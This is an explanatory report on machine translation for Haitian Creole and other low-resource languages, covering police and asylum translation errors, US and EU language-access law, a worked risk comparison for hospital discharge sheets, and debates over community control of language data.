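The most recent of the translation app cases also favored the police. In July 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit approved a Kentucky trooper's use of Google Translate to get a driver's consent to a search, according to Casemine's *Digital Translation and Consent Searches*. The driver had argued that he said "yes" because of a defective translation.

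The Ohio case, *State v. Arce* (2025), shows that language barriers can also undermine consent to a search when police don't use translation software. A Spanish-speaking driver repeatedly held out his phone so that someone on the line could interpret. The officer refused and asked in English, "You're good if we look?" When he didn't understand, she said, "I said you're okay with us looking in the vehicle," and he shrugged and replied, "No problem." The court found that he had not given valid consent. A translation app might well have worked better than questioning him in English.

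All the app cases involved Spanish, one of the languages that software translates best. The main faults were in how officers used the tool, such as asking a short question with no context, keeping no record or not calling an interpreter. A driver who spoke only Haitian Creole would face the same risks with weaker software. Like Spanish, Creole has different verbs for looking for a car (*chèche*) and searching it (*fouye*), and a system could easily pick the wrong verb.

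### Why there are no error rates outside medicine

The asylum and police reports describe individual cases. They show that such errors happen but, unlike the hospital studies, don't give error rates.

The known cases may understate or overstate how often machine translation fails. Many errors probably go unnoticed, because asylum files are confidential and an applicant who can't read English may never learn that a translation changed the story. But Respond's translators mostly see cases where something has gone wrong, courts rule on consent only when police have found something and the defendant objects, and journalists rarely report on translations that caused no trouble.

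A study of asylum claims could start with a random sample of closed files, used with the applicants' permission. Translators would compare each original statement with its English machine translation and count changes to people, dates, places and the order of events. They would also need to check human translations this way, since the 2010 volunteers left things out too. Police departments could start more simply, by saving what the officer typed, what the app displayed and which version of the app was in use, because in the Kansas case even the officer's exact question was missing.

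## Legal duties and the choice between machine translation and none

A Miami hospital probably breaks a federal rule if it gives a Haitian parent an unchecked machine translation of a discharge sheet, but it may well be within the law if it provides the sheet in English and an interpreter explains it by phone. Two American laws govern these choices. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to organizations that receive federal money, and Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 applies to health care. Since 2025 the federal government has greatly narrowed its enforcement of Title VI, but the Section 1557 rule on machine translation is still in force.

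### Title VI and English-only services

Title VI forbids discrimination based on race, color or national origin in federally funded programs, but it doesn't mention language. In 1970 the federal health and education department said that excluding people with limited English could be discrimination based on national origin. The Supreme Court agreed in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), a case about pupils of Chinese ancestry in San Francisco whose schools taught them only in English. In 2000 President Clinton's Executive Order 13166 directed agencies to improve access for people with limited English and to write guidance for the organizations they funded.

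Much of this policy depended on the idea of disparate impact, under which a practice can discriminate through its effects, whatever its purpose. An English-only discharge sheet is the same for every patient, but someone who reads only Haitian Creole can't use it. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about Alabama's English-only driving test, the Supreme Court held that individuals could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI. They could still complain to a federal agency, which could enforce its own regulations.

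That route has now largely closed. On 1 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States and revoked Clinton's order. The Justice Department withdrew its 2002 guidance to funding recipients the same month. In its *Notice of Intent to Issue this Rescission of Guidance*, the department said that denying language help could still be evidence of discrimination in some circumstances.

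Attorney General Pam Bondi went further that July in a memorandum to all federal agencies, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (Department of Justice, 2025). She urged agencies to consider English-only services where the law allows them, though they could keep the translations they needed for their work. She also urged them to add a note to any translation stating that the English version is authoritative. She encouraged "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation", mainly to save money. Bondi promised draft guidance within 180 days, or by January 2026, and suspended the government's language access website in the meantime.

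The memorandum's legal argument is that language and national origin are different. It cites a 1983 appeals court decision that allowed the government to give English-only forms to Hispanic applicants for disability benefits. It also acknowledges decisions that treat the two as closely linked. It says an agency could use language to hide intentional discrimination, but that this is rare.

The regulations soon changed to match. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules (Federal Register, 2025). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did the same on 23 July 2026. Earlier that month the Department of Homeland Security withdrew its language guidance in its *Notice of Rescission of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients* (2026). According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*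 (2026), people with disparate-impact claims now have effectively no recourse under Title VI.

HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. But suppose a hospital translates its instructions into Spanish and not Haitian Creole because it has more Spanish-speaking patients. A Haitian patient would have to show that the hospital meant to disadvantage Haitians, and the hospital could point to its patient numbers as an innocent explanation.

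The executive order and Bondi's memorandum apply only to federal agencies, as the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* points out. They don't change what hospitals must do. They matter more directly to Haitians who deal with immigration officials, including those whose asylum claims depend on an accurate translation.

### Human review under Section 1557

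Hospitals have a more specific duty under Section 1557. The current rule, HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), took effect on 5 July 2024. According to the National Health Law Program (2025), it covers virtually every organization in the health care system. It requires reasonable steps to give each patient with limited English meaningful access to care. The duty extends to patients' companions, such as a Haitian mother with limited English whose child is the patient and speaks English.

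When the law requires a written translation, the hospital must use a qualified translator. It can start with a machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result if any of three conditions applies:

- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations, still showed this wording in February 2026. Summaries of the rule often leave out its conditions. Wu and colleagues, for example, describe it as if it covered all translations. A hospital could probably use unchecked machine translation for a parking notice, but a discharge sheet with doses and warning signs meets all three conditions.

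HHS has never banned machine translation in health care. When it wrote an earlier version of the rule in 2016, some people asked for a ban because they considered the software inaccurate on medical vocabulary, especially in less common languages. Slator reports that HHS refused because a ban might "unintentionally stifle innovation".

The rule doesn't require a written translation of every document, and a hospital can often meet its duty by providing an interpreter. But discharge papers must come with a notice that free language help is available, written in at least the 15 languages most common among the state's residents with limited English. In Florida, these include Haitian Creole, so a parent there may receive a notice in Creole attached to instructions in English.

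In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The rest remains in force, according to an HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026). The court found that HHS had read more into the ban on sex discrimination than the underlying law, Title IX, contained. Section 1557 takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI, which the government now reads as covering only intentional discrimination. An opponent could therefore argue that the rule's language provisions also go too far, though the court did not rule on this question.

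| Measure | Main effect on translation | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Title VI (1964) | Bans national-origin discrimination in federally funded programs | Justice Department and HHS enforce it only against intentional discrimination |
| Section 1557 rule (2024) | Requires human review of important machine translations in health care | Language provisions in force, June 2026 |
| Executive Order 14224 (March 2025) | Makes English official and revokes the 2000 order | Homeland Security was still applying it in July 2026 |
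| Justice Department memorandum (July 2025) | Encourages English-only services and machine translation in federal agencies | Followed by the rule changes of December 2025 and July 2026 |

### Translation in European criminal cases

European Union law on criminal cases bases language assistance on the right to a fair trial, so suspects don't have to prove discrimination to get it. Under Directive 2010/64/EU, suspects who don't understand the language of the case have a right to an interpreter during police questioning and court hearings. They also have a right to written translations of essential documents, including the charges and the judgment. The state pays for both, even if the court convicts them. American federal courts provide interpreters for defendants too, but the directive is unusually explicit about written documents and lets suspects complain about poor quality.

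The directive applies in French Guiana, an overseas part of France with a large Haitian community. A Haitian Creole speaker on trial there can demand a translation of the charges, even if few translators are available.

The directive doesn't mention machine translation. It requires translations good enough to keep the proceedings fair, whereas the American health rule specifies who must check them. A court might therefore accept an accurate machine translation, though a suspect who reads only Creole would need help to check it. The directive also allows an oral summary instead of a written translation if the proceedings remain fair. It doesn't cover hospitals, which fall under the American rule in the United States.

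### Why some doctors want looser rules

One argument for unchecked machine translation is that patients often get no translation now. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8 percent of patients who preferred another language got discharge instructions in it. A professional translation can take days, and by then the family has gone home. A mostly correct machine translation may still let a parent know which medicine to give and when to come back.

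Anyaegbuna and colleagues cite a survey in which 57 percent of American physicians used AI translation or planned to within a year. But *Harnessing Generative AI to Improve Patient Communication and Reduce Disparities*, from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), reports that the human review rule limits its use. It also reports that medical records software companies such as Epic are unlikely to automate translation until it is settled who is liable for errors. Two UCSF doctors are trying to collect better evidence on error rates.

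Keeping machine translation out of the hospital may simply move it to the parent's phone, because the rule binds only the hospital. A parent given an English sheet can photograph it and use Google Translate. A hospital that used machine translation itself could at least choose a better system, add a glossary and keep a copy of what the family received.

### Why others want to keep human review

Opponents worry that the software may replace human translators as well as fill gaps. Once a hospital can produce a Creole sheet in seconds, its managers have less reason to pay for a translator. Bondi's memorandum makes this worry more concrete by suggesting that agencies use money saved on translation to teach English. *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*, a 2025 guide for hospitals, lists translators' fear of losing their jobs among the obstacles to adoption. It recommends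 treating machine output as a first draft and keeping the Section 1557 review rule.

Their other objection is that patients who don't speak English bear the risk of errors. A doctor who can't read Creole won't notice a wrong dose, and neither will a parent who can't read the English original. A parent given a sheet in English knows they can't understand it and may ask a nurse or a relative, but a fluent mistranslation gives them no reason to ask. If hospitals accept this risk only for patients who don't speak English, those patients get a lower standard of care, and the standard is lowest for speakers of the languages that software translates worst.

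Section 1557 already entitles patients to meaningful access, so treating no translation as the default alternative to machine translation is misleading. A hospital that provides neither a translation nor an interpreter may be breaking the law, and its failure is a weak reason to relax the rule. Still, a right that nobody enforces does little for a patient who goes home with a sheet in English. Which policy does more good depends on how many patients now get no language help, and on whether machine translation would reach them or replace professional translators and interpreters.

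### A comparison for 1,000 families

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 children whose parents read Haitian Creole but not English. The comparison below uses these assumptions:

- Professionals translate the instructions for 80 families, in line with the 8 percent figure. The other 920 get English only.
- A sheet has a 23.3 percent chance of a dangerous error if a machine translates it and 8.3 percent if a professional does. These are the Haitian Creole rates for Google Translate and professionals in the 2024 discharge test, treated here as rates per sheet.
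- A machine translation that a professional has corrected is as safe as a fully professional one. Correction takes 7.1 minutes instead of 16.8, the averages from the 2025 post-editing trial, so the same translators can serve 189 families instead of 80.
- A share *x* of parents with an English sheet miss something equally dangerous. Some avoid this because an interpreter or a relative explains the sheet.

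The most important unknown is *x*, so the table shows how many of the 1,000 families would have a dangerous error or misunderstanding at each of two values of *x*.

| What families receive | *x* = 20% | *x* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Professional 80, English only 920 | 191 | 467 |
| Professional 80, unchecked machine 920 | 221 | 221 |
| Unchecked machine 1,000 | 233 | 233 |
| Corrected machine 189, English only 811 | 178 | 421 |
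| Corrected machine 189, unchecked machine 811 | 205 | 205 |

Unchecked machine translation with an error rate of 23.3 percent puts fewer families in danger than English sheets only if more than 23.3 percent of parents given the English sheets miss something dangerous. If half of them do, translation more than halves the number of families in danger, but if only a fifth do, it increases that number. For a current model with an error rate of 5 percent, the break-even point would be 5 percent.

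Replacing the professionals adds only 12 cases here because so few families had one. It costs far more where human translation is common. Let *p* be the share of families with a professional translation, *m* the machine's error rate and *h* the professional's. Giving everyone unchecked machine translation reduces the total only if:

(1 − *p*) × (*x* − *m*) > *p* × (*m* − *h*)

The left side is the gain for families who had English only, and the right side is the loss for families who had a professional. If professionals already translate for 600 of the 1,000 families, replacing them all with the machine helps only if *x* exceeds about 46 percent. At *x* = 50 percent, full replacement reduces the number of families in danger from 250 to 233. Keeping the professionals and using the machine only for the other 400 families reduces the number to 143.

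The table also gives every problem equal weight. If a hidden mistranslation is three times as harmful as an English sheet that the parent knows is unreadable, the break-even value of *x* rises from 23.3 to 70 percent. With the older software tested in Seattle, 97 percent of complete Somali sheets had at least one serious error, so there would be almost no case for unchecked use even without that extra weight. Whether unchecked machine translation is better than none can therefore depend on the language, even within the same hospital.

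Corrected translation works best for the families who receive it, but 811 of the 1,000 still go without it. Hospitals could provide it to more families by sharing translators or by having doctors reuse sentences that a translator has already checked.

### The Stanford proposal for approving systems

In February 2026, Anyaegbuna and other Stanford researchers proposed a way to decide when a hospital can rely on an AI translation system. According to Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different*, the main test would be whether patients can pick out the safe course of action after reading the translated instructions, because an accurate translation can still use words they don't know. This test would also catch a clearly worded translation that gives the wrong dose, as long as researchers marked the answers against the English original.

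Readers would have to understand the machine translation at a level "non-inferior" to a certified human translation. To test this, researchers first choose a margin, the largest loss in comprehension they could accept, and then check whether the results rule out a larger one. Suppose 85 percent of 400 parents answer correctly after reading the human translation, and 83 percent of another 400 do after reading the machine translation. The difference is 2 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 points worse to 3 points better. The machine translation would pass with a margin of 10 points and fail with a margin of 5. With the same percentages but only 100 parents in each group, it would fail both, because the interval would extend to about 12 points worse.

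Choosing the margin is partly a moral judgment about how much extra risk patients should bear. The Stanford researchers want the strictest thresholds where an error could kill someone, such as in instructions for dangerous medicines.

They would also require different amounts of evidence for different languages. For a well-studied combination such as GPT-4o and Spanish, hospitals would mostly monitor whether performance stayed stable. For languages with little text online, including Haitian Creole, independent organizations would have to run new studies of each system before any hospital used it on patients. The same would apply to new or high-risk uses. A public register, modeled on the one for clinical trials, would list every study so that companies couldn't publish only the favorable ones. Small hospitals could then rely on shared results instead of running their own tests.

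No test described so far meets this standard for Haitian Creole. Anyaegbuna and colleagues' own test of newer models included no patients, and they say that showing equivalence would require a non-inferiority test with a margin chosen in advance. Martos and colleagues used a non-inferiority design in Seattle but didn't test patients' understanding. Even in Spanish, machine translation passed on adequacy and severity of errors but failed on meaning and fluency. In Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali, it failed on every measure.

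Stricter testing protects the patients at greatest risk, but it could make them wait longest for a translation system. A company can expect far fewer customers for a Creole system than for a Spanish one, so it may never pay for the Creole study. The proposal would work better if a public body funded studies in these languages. The researchers could also add a third group of parents, who would receive what the hospital provides now. If most of them got an English sheet and a short phone call, a system could be worse than professional translation but still much safer than current practice. Regulators might then allow it temporarily for families who would otherwise have no written translation, while requiring the hospital to keep its human translators.

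## Who collects the data and who controls the systems

A public body can pay to test a Haitian Creole system, but by then a developer usually owns it and has chosen its training text and spelling. Critics argue that when outsiders make all these decisions, translation technology repeats a colonial pattern, even if speakers find it useful.

Colonizers used translation too, so the comparison is partly literal. *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (Mager et al., 2023) describes how missionaries in the Americas translated the Bible into Indigenous languages partly to change their speakers' cultures. In Zoquipan, the first author's community in Mexico, Christians' use of one such translation led to an internal conflict. Bibles are now among the main training texts for small languages.

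### Steven Bird's case for serving shared languages first

Steven Bird spent decades building tools to record endangered languages. In 2015 he began working in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, and living in an Aboriginal community there changed his mind about much of his earlier work. *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (Bird, 2020) starts with how researchers define the problem as a lack of data and so set out to collect more. Bird cites a speech scientist who didn't need to meet anyone who spoke the language being studied. The scientist asked a linguist for recordings and translations but didn't want the linguist's dictionary or transcriptions, because the technical challenge was to manage without them.

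Bird then argues that data cannot address the reasons languages disappear. Families stop passing a language on to their children, often after governments have suppressed it. He finds little evidence that 25 years of recording endangered languages has done much to save them. Because many of these communities lost control over their affairs, a project that takes more control away could make things worse. The community should therefore decide whether it wants technology, for what purpose, and who may use its recordings.

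Many Indigenous communities speak one language among themselves and another with outsiders, such as clinics, shops and government offices. Bird (2022), in *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, calls the second a contact language and considers it the better target for translation software because people already use it for official business. It may be a creole or a regional variety of English. In his example, software translates an emergency message from French into English, a local person retells it in Aboriginal English, and other people pass it on in their own languages.

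The same paper describes a case in which better translation would not have helped because the advice itself was bad. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Australian authorities told Yolŋu people in Arnhem Land to wash their hands and stand apart from each other. Elders objected that the message bypassed their authority and treated people as separate bodies instead of members of families and clans. Many households were also too crowded for anyone to stand apart. Bird suggests that "stay in your family groups" would have made more sense.

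In *Must NLP be Extractive?*, Bird (2024) distinguishes about 500 languages that are supported by institutions such as schools from the other 6,500 or so, which are mainly oral. He thinks translation software should serve the first group in all their varieties, and that the second group needs a different approach. He recalls a colleague who thought a translation app could help a woman in Switzerland learn family cooking from her grandmother in Nigeria. Bird asked which of more than 20 Yoruba dialects the app would use, and what it would do with ingredients that have no English name. The woman already spoke some Yoruba and wanted to learn more, so he sketched software that would help her talk to her grandmother directly.

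Bird's argument supports a Haitian Creole system. In his 2022 paper, he names Haitian Creole and Zulu as languages that institutions are developing with a standard spelling and literature, and he recommends more support for creoles. But the term "contact language" doesn't fit Haiti well, because most Haitians speak only Creole and have no other language for dealing with outsiders.

Bird's plan works less well for people who speak only a small oral language. It depends on having a bilingual person nearby whom the speaker trusts. A patient alone in a city hospital may have nobody to interpret, and a woman describing violence at home may not want a relative to do it. Bird's evidence comes mostly from Arnhem Land, where he works with Kunwinjku, a language with about 2,000 speakers. Because Quechua has millions of speakers, many more of them are likely to lack an interpreter they trust.

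### What speakers ask for

Many speakers want translation software, which is the simplest reply to the critics. *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs* (Lent, Ogueji and colleagues, 2022) draws on conversations with experts on several creoles and a survey of 37 speakers recruited on Twitter and Reddit. Respondents reported which languages they used in daily life and with technology, such as text messages, email and home assistants. Thirty-five answered in English and two in French.

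Opinions on developing technology in local languages ranged from enthusiasm to asking why anyone would waste time on it. The biggest factor was how well a community spoke the local prestige language, usually English, French or Portuguese. In Haiti, where few people speak French, demand for technology in Creole was high. Speakers of Hawaiian Pidgin, nearly all of whom also speak English well, had trouble thinking of a use for technology in Pidgin. They would have preferred navigation software that understood their accent and pronounced local street names correctly.

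Official acceptance affected demand for language tools too. Most speakers of Papiamento and of Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, also know a prestige language. But Papiamento is an official language in Aruba, and its speakers were more likely than Singlish speakers to want tools for their language.

Respondents most often asked for speech technology, because people speak many creoles far more than they write them. Several communities also wanted machine translation. Some hoped to use it to get information from elsewhere, and in Louisiana it could provide more reading material for people relearning the local creole. Haitians mostly welcomed spell-checkers, while speakers of Nigerian Pidgin rejected them as a limit on how they use their language. Respondents complained that their phones "corrected" Creole words into English or French.

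Robinson and colleagues later cited this survey as showing that creole speakers "highly desired" machine translation. The survey doesn't support such a broad claim, since the respondents were volunteers interested in the subject and wanted different things. It also left out anyone who couldn't answer in English or French, which in Haiti is most of the population, including the people who would gain most from translation. The paper doesn't report how many of the 37 respondents spoke Haitian Creole.

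*What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (2024) mentions a larger survey, of 144 Mauritian Creole speakers, but that survey appears to have focused on whether and why people used the language online.

Mager and colleagues put similar questions to 22 Indigenous activists, teachers and community leaders from the Americas, including speakers of Aymara, Maya, Quechua and Zapotec. To the researchers' surprise, a strong majority thought machine translation would benefit their language. Everyday conversation was the most popular use, with 15 votes, followed by health, education and culture with 14 each. But only slightly more than half wanted researchers to publish an experimental system that made many mistakes. Opponents feared that learners would pick up the errors.

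Participants also named things that software should not translate, such as ceremonial secrets and healers' songs. Some communities hold meetings in their own language because outsiders can't follow it, and they would lose that protection as translation software improves.

Demand seems much weaker in Canada. Bird's 2022 paper quotes the researcher Roland Kuhn, who found that the Indigenous communities he had spoken with, apart from the Inuit, showed little interest in translation between their language and English or French. They preferred tools for teaching and using the language. This fits the pattern among creole speakers, since people who already know English gain little from translation into it. A survey in one country is therefore a poor guide to what speakers want in another.

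### Meta, Masakhane and Te Hiku Media

Developers have shared control with speakers to very different degrees. Meta chose the languages for *No Language Left Behind* after interviewing some speakers, and it paid professionals to translate the test sentences. For Omnilingual MT, Meta also commissioned new passages from linguists and translators. But most of the training text in both projects already existed, and its writers had no say in how Meta used it.

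Alastruey and colleagues hope communities will build on their methods, and have made the BOUQuET test set, its human ratings and a leaderboard freely available. Speakers can use these to compare systems, but the release gives them no say over what Meta does next.

The two projects have produced more evidence on quality than any community effort. Their size also helps explain their weaknesses. A company working on 200 languages can't easily tell whether a contractor's Hausa is good, and it took native speakers outside Meta to find the mistakes in the Hausa test sentences.

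Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu, is a network of researchers and volunteers, most of them African. In 2020 Wilhelmina Nekoto and dozens of co-authors described its first large translation project. Translators, programmers and other speakers worked together, and people without formal training could join. The group published results for more than 30 languages, and speakers judged the output for about a third of them. Even with local participation, the project trained most of its systems on religious text from the Jehovah's Witnesses website.

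Later Masakhane work moved beyond scripture. In 2022 a team collected news translations in 16 African languages and found that a few thousand careful translations could greatly improve an existing multilingual model. Members now also test other developers' systems. The 2026 readiness report on African languages lists Masakhane as an affiliation for all four of its authors.

That report illustrates how hard it is to compete with large companies. Azime and colleagues tested Lugha-Llama, a model with 8 billion parameters adapted for African languages. It scored 22.1 out of 100 for translation into those languages, less than half the score of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini is probably much larger, so the comparison doesn't show that a focus on African languages lowers quality.

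Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to five Māori tribes. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people read Māori phrases aloud, producing more than 300 hours of recordings in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition software, which by 2024 could transcribe Māori with 92 percent accuracy. When the American company Lionbridge tried to buy Māori speech data, Te Hiku refused to sell.

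| | Meta | Masakhane | Te Hiku Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Company staff, after some interviews | Researchers and volunteers in each project | A broadcaster that belongs to five tribes |
| Who gets paid | Staff, linguists and translators | Mostly volunteers in 2020; grants for some later work | Staff; readers volunteered |
| What they produced | Translation models for 202 and about 1,600 languages, plus test sets | Translation systems, datasets and tests for African languages | Māori recordings and speech recognition |
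| Evidence on quality | Automatic scores and human ratings | Automatic scores, with human ratings for some languages | Accuracy of transcription, not translation |

Nobody has compared these approaches on the same language with the same budget, so it is unclear whether community control improves translation. Community control probably helps with errors that only speakers notice, such as a word that is correct but sounds foreign, but it can't replace large amounts of text or computing power.

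### Why small research groups need open data

A small group can now build a useful system if others have published their models and data. In *AfriNLLB*, Moslem, Wassie and Abebe (2026), who are based in Ireland and Ethiopia, started with the smallest model from *No Language Left Behind*. They collected public translations for ten African languages, including Wolof, Somali and Zulu, and for Arabic, French, Portuguese and Spanish. They checked the African translations with a scoring model from Masakhane. They then removed a third of the layers in the part of the network that produces the translation and retrained the rest on a single graphics card.

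The new model took 57 percent less time to translate the test sentences than Meta's original. Its average chrF++ score for translation from English rose from 47.9 to 50.1, although this average includes the four larger languages. From French into Wolof and Lingala, the score rose from 33.4 to 35.1. The researchers published their models, code and training data, so another group can continue the work.

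Open data also lets a large company use a community's data to improve a commercial product without owing the community anything. In the survey by Mager and colleagues, most participants wanted data to be public but disagreed about who should own it. About 29 percent of the answers favored the community, 21 percent the speakers who took part and 17 percent the outside researchers. Some participants suggested Creative Commons licences, which are standard terms for free sharing. Because these licences were not designed for Indigenous communities, the researchers doubted that they were suitable.

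Restricting the data can also harm speakers if the wrong people control access. One participant complained that academics and libraries held recordings from the participant's community that the public couldn't hear. Restrictions protect a community only if it can use the material and decide who else can.

Suppose a radio station in Haiti wants to share a large set of Creole transcripts with English translations. The table shows how the terms it sets would affect three possible users.

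| Terms | Student in Port-au-Prince | Haitian start-up | Large foreign company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | Free | Free | Free |
| Non-commercial use only | Free | Cannot use it in a product | Cannot use it in a product |
| Permission for each use | Must ask | Must ask | Must ask |
| Free locally, paid abroad | Free | Free | Pays |

A ban on commercial use stops start-ups as well as the large technology companies it may be aimed at. Meta released its 2022 translation model on non-commercial terms, so an African company can't simply put it in an app and sell it.

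Te Hiku requires people to get permission before using the data it holds. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, a Māori idea of guardianship, and treats Te Hiku as the data's caretaker, not its owner. Others can use the data only if they respect Māori values and return the benefits to Māori people. This gives the community control over its own recordings, but someone has to judge every request, and researchers with little time, such as students, may choose to work on a language with fewer conditions.

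In 2025 South African researchers proposed a licence called Esethu, which they first used for a set of isiXhosa recordings. Its purpose is to make outside companies pay for commercial use and to fund more data collection with the money. The idea is promising, but a company will pay only if it can't get similar material for free.

Web scraping weakens all these licences. In 2023 Te Hiku's staff objected that OpenAI had trained its speech model Whisper on more than 1,300 hours of audio labeled as Māori, gathered from the internet. Te Hiku's licence covered its own collection and gave it no control over other Māori audio online. Community projects can also lose access to data that others control. The Jehovah's Witnesses text that Masakhane used in 2020 was later removed from the main public archive because of copyright, so a small group wanting to repeat the work could no longer download it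 there.

Bird avoided the problem by keeping a dataset inside the community that made it. For his 2024 paper, he walked the same route with eight people in Arnhem Land, one at a time, and stopped at 18 places so that each guide could explain what was there. The recordings total about 1 hour and 41 minutes. A senior elder approved the route, the guides received the standard rate for cultural work, and only people in the community can use the recordings. People had often stayed away from his earlier language projects, but everyone was eager to take part in this one. The collection helps newcomers learn Kunwinjku, but it is far too small to train a translation system, and outsiders can't check it.

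### Agreements with Meta and Google in 2025

Large companies have begun making agreements with institutions instead of relying only on web text. In February 2025 Meta and UNESCO invited partners to contribute speech recordings, written text and translated sentences. Meta offered technical workshops and said it would make the resulting models freely available. The government of Nunavut, a largely Inuit territory in northern Canada, was one of the first partners. This fits Kuhn's observation that the Inuit were the exception in wanting machine translation.

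An elected government such as Nunavut's can speak for a language community with more authority than a few dozen interviewees, and it can refuse to provide more data if the results are poor. But Meta trains the models and decides how long to support them, so Nunavut's influence depends on how much Meta needs its help.

Google took a different approach in 2025, when it announced $3 million for a Masakhane center that would support more than 40 African languages. The grant leaves more of the work to African researchers, but it also makes Masakhane partly dependent on a company whose translation systems its members evaluate.

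### Who took part in the Creole projects

Shurtz and colleagues had limited success in involving speakers in Kreyòl-MT. Few of the researchers they contacted in the communities replied, and their team included only one native speaker of a creole, Martinican. The team had two second-language speakers each of Haitian Creole and Nigerian Pidgin, and one each of Guadeloupean Creole, Louisiana Creole and Ghanaian Pidgin. It had no proficient speaker of the other 35 languages.

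The low response may reflect poor contact details or busy researchers as much as opposition. People also had little reason to reply to strangers who asked for data and could offer only a better translation system later. Offering a paid role or a share in the decisions might have brought more replies, though the project didn't test this.

The team released about 11.6 million of its 14.5 million translated sentences, including about 95 percent of those for Haitian Creole. It kept the rest private because it did not have the right to publish everything it had collected. The researchers acknowledge that some sources, such as collections of stories, may not have been meant for machine translation. Even if an open licence made it legal to use such a book, its writers might have wanted to be asked first.

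Shurtz and colleagues expect people who speak only a creole to benefit most from translation. Many of them can't read well, so the team recommends more work on speech. Speakers also asked for this in the 2022 survey, but Kreyòl-MT covers only text because that was what the researchers could find.

The 2025 creole translation competition tried to give speakers a larger role. Its organizers, who included two researchers at the University of the West Indies in Jamaica, acknowledged that earlier projects had treated creoles as a single group and given little attention to each community's needs. They offered tutoring and help with writing papers. They required competent speakers to translate or correct every sentence in any new dataset, and asked teams that paired a creole with a language other than English or French to explain why the pair would matter to its speakers.

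None of the five teams chose Haitian Creole, even though it has by far the most speakers of any creole in the Caribbean and the organizers had offered extra Haitian training text to anyone who asked.
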